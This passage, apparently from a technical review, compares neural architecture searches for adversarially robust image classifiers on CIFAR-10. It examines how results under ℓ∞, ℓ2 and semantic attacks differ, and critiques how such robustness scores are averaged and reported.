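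They suggest two reasons for NERO-Net's weaker ℓ∞ result. It has 26.72 million parameters to NSGA-Net's 3.37 million, so it may need more data and training time, and the shared training settings may suit small networks better. But with the same weights, NERO-Net is more accurate than NSGA-Net under ℓ2 attacks, and the two networks' clean accuracies are within a point of each other, so poor training alone doesn't easily explain why their ranking reverses. Size alone doesn't easily explain it either, since ℓ∞ accuracy rose slightly when Guo and colleagues enlarged RobNet-large almost fivefold.

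Under the first-order rule, this pattern would appear if NERO-Net's gradients were spread over more pixel values than NSGA-Net's. Measuring the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of both networks' gradients would test this with little computation.

The ℓ2 test omitted FAB and Square Attack. This probably matters little, because those two attacks lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points under ℓ∞, and early checks under ℓ2 looked similar. A bigger limit is that the experiment compares only one pair of networks. It shows that the ranking of two architectures can reverse between the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models even when both are trained the same way, but not how often this happens.

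Valentim and colleagues conclude that guiding the search towards ℓ∞ robustness also improved ℓ2 robustness. To support that, they would need to compare NERO-Net with similarly sized networks evolved in the same search space for clean accuracy alone.

### Evolved networks that nobody trained to resist attacks

Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes (2022) had already found a network that behaves differently under the two norms, in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches*. They varied both the norm and the attack algorithm, and attacked published networks from two evolutionary searches, DENSER and NSGA-Net, with a hand-designed WideResNet-28-10 as a baseline. They used the published weights, all from standard training, and took the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 from RobustBench and other sources.

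Iterative attacks reduced the evolved networks' accuracy to below 0.25% in both norms, except for DENSER under ℓ2. Its accuracy there fell from 93.70% to 21.76% with 100 steps of the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start,. With 50 steps and ten random restarts, it fell to 18.10%. This further drop suggests that the attacks still missed some adversarial examples, so DENSER's true robust accuracy is probably below 18.10%. The NSGA-Net designs were more accurate than DENSER under one-step attacks, so the attack algorithm affected the ranking too.

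The ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 may be the weaker of the two attacks for DENSER, so its result doesn't necessarily mean that it is especially resistant to ℓ2 changes. If the ℓ2 attack is weaker, DENSER would also keep some accuracy at a small ℓ∞ budget.

Preprocessing is another possible cause. The program for DENSER subtracts the average image, while the one for NSGA-Net also divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges any perturbation before it reaches the first layer. Valentim and colleagues warn that this may harm robustness. But the division enlarges the differences between clean images by the same factor, so a network can compensate with smaller weights. If preprocessing matters, the 2022 results compare whole systems and not just architectures.

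NERO-Net comes from a modified version of DENSER, and it too kept some ℓ2 accuracy under PGD after standard training. Both search spaces allow several fully connected layers at the end of the network, and NERO-Net has four before its output layer. Removing those layers and retraining would show whether they contribute to this accuracy. The two cases also limit the argument for using FGSM in the search, because an ℓ2 PGD attack at 0.5 could have distinguished NERO-Net from NSGA-Net.

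### Several algorithms under one norm

*Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks* (Liu and Jin, 2021) introduces MORAS, a search that uses five attacks. Four are white-box ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255: FGSM, BIM, PGD-7, and FFGSM, which is FGSM from a random starting point. The fifth transfers FGSM examples made on another network, VGG-19, with a listed budget of 0.007. The attacks differ in algorithm and, in one case, in budget and the attacker's knowledge, but all five use the ℓ∞ norm.

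To save computation, Liu and Jin tested each candidate with one attack drawn at random. Raw error rates under different attacks aren't comparable, so they first measured 18 hand-designed networks and converted each candidate's error into

score = (error − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of those networks' errors under attack i. A candidate that drew a strong attack was thus judged against what is normal for that attack. They left out the C&W attack partly because it would have reduced nearly every architecture to zero.

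Two searches served as controls, one with FGSM alone and one for clean accuracy alone. The table lists the eight resulting CIFAR-10 networks in order of PGD accuracy (in percent) after all eight received the same adversarial training.

| Search used | Clean | PGD-7 | FGSM | FFGSM | VGG-19 transfer | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks | 84.10 | 39.71 | 42.55 | 40.11 | 45.02 | 74.40 |
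| Five attacks | 84.24 | 38.28 | 41.00 | 38.70 | 43.35 | 74.77 |
| FGSM only | 83.32 | 37.90 | 40.72 | 38.26 | 43.38 | 73.68 |
| FGSM only | 81.52 | 37.89 | 40.48 | 38.22 | 43.18 | 72.19 |
| Five attacks | 83.86 | 37.72 | 40.24 | 38.03 | 42.80 | 73.79 |
| FGSM only | 81.96 | 37.33 | 39.73 | 37.61 | 42.50 | 72.14 |
| Clean accuracy | 83.58 | 36.97 | 39.47 | 37.39 | 42.14 | 73.58 |
| Five attacks | 83.29 | 36.21 | 38.55 | 36.59 | 40.93 | 73.56 |

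PGD, FGSM and FFGSM rank the eight networks in the same order, and the transfer attack swaps only two that differ by 0.03 points. Wu and colleagues found similarly close agreement between FGSM and PGD on a much larger scale. Once candidates have had adversarial training, drawing among these attacks gives a search almost no more information than using FGSM alone.

The BIM column is the exception, and it looks wrong. BIM takes seven steps and FGSM takes one, so accuracy at the same budget should be lower under BIM, but it is over 30 points higher. The BIM ranking also nearly matches the clean ranking, as it would if the attack had run with a much smaller budget. The transfer results are hard to believe too, since a replayed one-step attack at 0.007 should not reduce accuracy almost as much as a white-box attack at more than four times that budget.

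Liu and Jin conclude that searching with five attacks gives the best overall performance. The best network from that search beats the best from the FGSM search by 1.8 points under PGD. But the networks from the two searches average 38.0% and 37.7%, and each search ran once.

They then trained the best design for longer, and its accuracy reached 58.41% under 50-step PGD, 10 points above a PreAct ResNet-18. Its accuracy was only one point lower under PGD than under FGSM, while the ResNet's was seven points lower. Such a small drop may mean that PGD was failing, and running AutoAttack could have checked this.

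*Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) returned to a single attack. The search used FGSM at 8/255 instead of PGD-7, which made each evaluation about eight times faster. The best design scored 52.7% under 100-step PGD, only 1.2 points above a ResNet-18. The follow-up used a different search space and training method, so the two margins aren't directly comparable, but the smaller one is closer to what other searches have found.

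The RC-NAS search in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* also varies the attack algorithm. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to shrink a large "teacher" network, first on random combinations of data set, attack and teacher, and then on one target combination. The final tests use PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, with 8/255 given as the PGD budget. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the smallest RC-NAS network scores 57.66%, compared with 54.42% for RobustResNet-A1, which researchers derived by rule and which needs a similar amount of computation.

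The agent chooses different layer widths and depths for different attacks, which the paper presents as an advantage. This is hard to justify within one threat model, because whoever deploys a network can't choose which algorithm an attacker will run.

The RC-NAS scores need careful interpretation. Under PGD, the smallest network's accuracy falls only from 61.05% at 4/255 to 60.15% at 16/255, and one rival network scores higher at 12/255 than at 8/255. The five networks that Wu and colleagues attacked lost most of their accuracy over a similar range. A likely reason for the difference is that RC-NAS seems to have made the attacked test images on the teacher network and reused them for every design. That would make the results a transfer test rather than a white-box one.

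### Colour changes, rotation and noise

*Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) varies the norm, the algorithm and the type of image change together. Its search scores each candidate architecture by the average of twelve accuracies: one on clean images, five under "semantic" attacks, one under a composite attack and five under norm-bounded attacks. Each semantic attack raises the loss by adjusting the image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast or rotation (by up to 10 degrees). The composite attack applies all five semantic attacks and PGD to the same image.

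The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results, in percent, after standard training. RNAS is a search method that favours networks whose internal features change little under attack. The semantic column is the average result over the five separate semantic attacks.

| Network | Clean | Semantic | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Composite | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' design | 92.3 | 86.5 | 52.4 | 77.4 | 12.5 | 71.75 |
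| RNAS | 91.6 | 85.7 | 52.2 | 78.6 | 11.4 | 71.36 |
| AdvRush | 93.9 | 88.8 | 37.6 | 73.2 | 8.6 | 68.51 |
| RACL | 93.3 | 88.0 | 35.0 | 70.6 | 7.9 | 67.04 |
| VGG19 | 92.3 | 84.7 | 47.0 | 75.6 | 8.8 | 69.11 |

Changing the norm barely affected the ranking of the study's eleven networks, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy under PGD. The semantic average, which covers a different type of perturbation, has almost no rank correlation with ℓ∞ accuracy (about −0.04). Its correlation with clean accuracy is much higher, at 0.80, probably because the semantic attacks are mild and take a single step.

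The high agreement between norms seems to conflict with NERO-Net's reversal, but the conditions differ. Sun and colleagues used standard training and small perturbations, where the first-order rule should work best. Their eleven networks also include weak ones, one of them randomly chosen, that do badly under both norms and so raise the correlation, although the top two networks still swap places between norms.

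The exact ℓ2 threat model is uncertain. Sun and colleagues list a magnitude of 1/255 for both norms, but an ℓ2 perturbation that small could hardly reduce GoogLeNet's accuracy from 94.5% to 65.6%. They probably either used a larger budget or meant 1/255 as the step size. One of the two columns labelled as a momentum attack under ℓ2 matches the ℓ∞ PGD results to within 1.2 points for every network, so its label is probably wrong. The norm-bounded scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 test images and a standard error of about 2 points. The 0.2-point lead over RNAS under ℓ∞ would then be a difference of one image.

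*DARTSRepair* (2022) uses random corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, instead of perturbations that an attacker chooses within a norm bound. It takes a network that a search has already found, collects a few images that the network misclassifies under one corruption, and uses them to refine the architecture. The corruptions vary widely in difficulty. A PC-DARTS network with 97% clean accuracy scores 49% under shot noise and 96% under brightness changes. A repair for one corruption therefore needs separate tests on the others.

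CRoZe (Ha, Kim and Hwang, 2023) scores networks before any training. It compares a network's features, parameters and gradients on clean images with those on perturbed ones, and gives higher scores to designs in which they stay consistent. The method is meant to find networks that are robust to many kinds of perturbation, using very little computation. A single score can't show which kinds a network resists, so the chosen network still has to be tested against each.

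| Search or study | What varied | Where | How it combined the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERO-Net | Norm and algorithm | Final test only | Separate scores |
| DENSER and NSGA-Net tests | Norm and algorithm | Final test only | Separate scores |
| MORAS | Algorithm; budget and attacker's knowledge for one attack | Search and test | One random attack per candidate, rescaled |
| RC-NAS | Algorithm | Search and test | One design per target attack |
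| Sun and colleagues' search | Norm, algorithm and type of change | Search and test | Average of twelve accuracies |
| DARTSRepair | Type of corruption | Refinement and test | One repair per corruption |
| CRoZe | Type of perturbation | Search and test | One score before training |

### Averages, worst cases and separate columns

Researchers who test against several threat models can average the accuracies, count only the images the network classifies correctly under all of them, or report each accuracy separately. The choice matters when comparing NERO-Net with NSGA-Net. After adversarial training, the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.8% for NERO-Net and 45.8% for NSGA-Net.

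The worst case per image is stricter. An image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every perturbation in either set, which amounts to one larger threat model. If a₁ and a₂ are the two robust accuracies and C is clean accuracy, the combined accuracy lies between

a₁ + a₂ − C and the smaller of a₁ and a₂

The lower limit applies when the two attacks defeat different images as far as possible, and the upper limit when the stronger attack defeats every image that the weaker one does. The measured scores put the combined accuracy between 9.6% and 34.0% for NERO-Net and between 6.7% and 40.0% for NSGA-Net. These ranges overlap, so the published percentages don't show which network is better. If most images that survive ℓ∞ also survive ℓ2, which seems likely given that ℓ∞ is the harder test for both networks, NSGA-Net's combined accuracy is about six points higher.

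Carlini's objection to DEEPSEC's averages applies here too, and the worst case across attacks better describes an attacker who can choose among them. But that worst case leaves out an attacker who combines several changes in one image. Sun and colleagues' own design keeps at least 79% accuracy under each semantic attack and 52.4% under ℓ∞ PGD, but 12.5% when the attacker applies them together.

Half of the twelve accuracies that Sun and colleagues average are measured on clean data or under semantic attacks. If semantic attacks, ℓ∞ PGD and ℓ2 PGD each get one third of the weight instead, RNAS moves ahead of their design, 72.2% to 72.1%. Neither this gap nor the one in the original average means much, but which network ranks as most "comprehensively robust" depends on the weights.

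MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, reports both average and worst-case robustness. They tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded, spatial and colour changes, each at 20 strengths. Defences had improved on average, but all 16 networks did worse than random guessing against their worst attack, which an average alone would have hidden. The worst-case score depends heavily on the strongest attack included, so one excessive budget can push every network's score to the bottom of the scale.

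### What wider coverage costs

Each threat model added to a search requires another attack on every candidate. Sun and colleagues' search took 2.5 GPU-days with all twelve evaluations. They reduced this to 1.5 GPU-days by merging evaluations whose results correlated above about 0.7, for example by using clean accuracy in place of accuracy under rotation. Using a small network to predict the average score reduced it to 0.5 GPU-days.

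The merging is weakly supported because it relied on only five sampled architectures. With so few, about one in ten unrelated pairs would pass that threshold by chance. Twelve evaluations make 66 pairs, so six or seven could pass by chance, and seven did. Some of those relationships are surely real, but five networks are too few to tell which. The three versions of the search ended within 0.4 points of each other, which is about the size of the winning design's lead over RNAS.

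Testing only the final networks under a second norm takes far less compute, and it was enough to reveal NERO-Net's reversal. However, it tests networks under a threat model they weren't trained for, which RobustBench's rankings exclude. This is acceptable in a study of architecture as long as every network had the same training and the paper reports this.

Each added threat model also needs its own budget, attack settings and weight, and two papers rarely use the same ones. Sun and colleagues' average of 71.75% can be compared with a score from another paper only if that paper repeated all twelve tests. Reporting each threat model in a separate column avoids this problem, because readers can compare the ℓ∞ column with other ℓ∞ results. If researchers also published which test images each network classified correctly under each attack, readers could calculate any combined score. For CIFAR-10,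 this would take 10,000 yes-or-no entries per attack, and it would show whether NERO-Net or NSGA-Net is better in the worst case.
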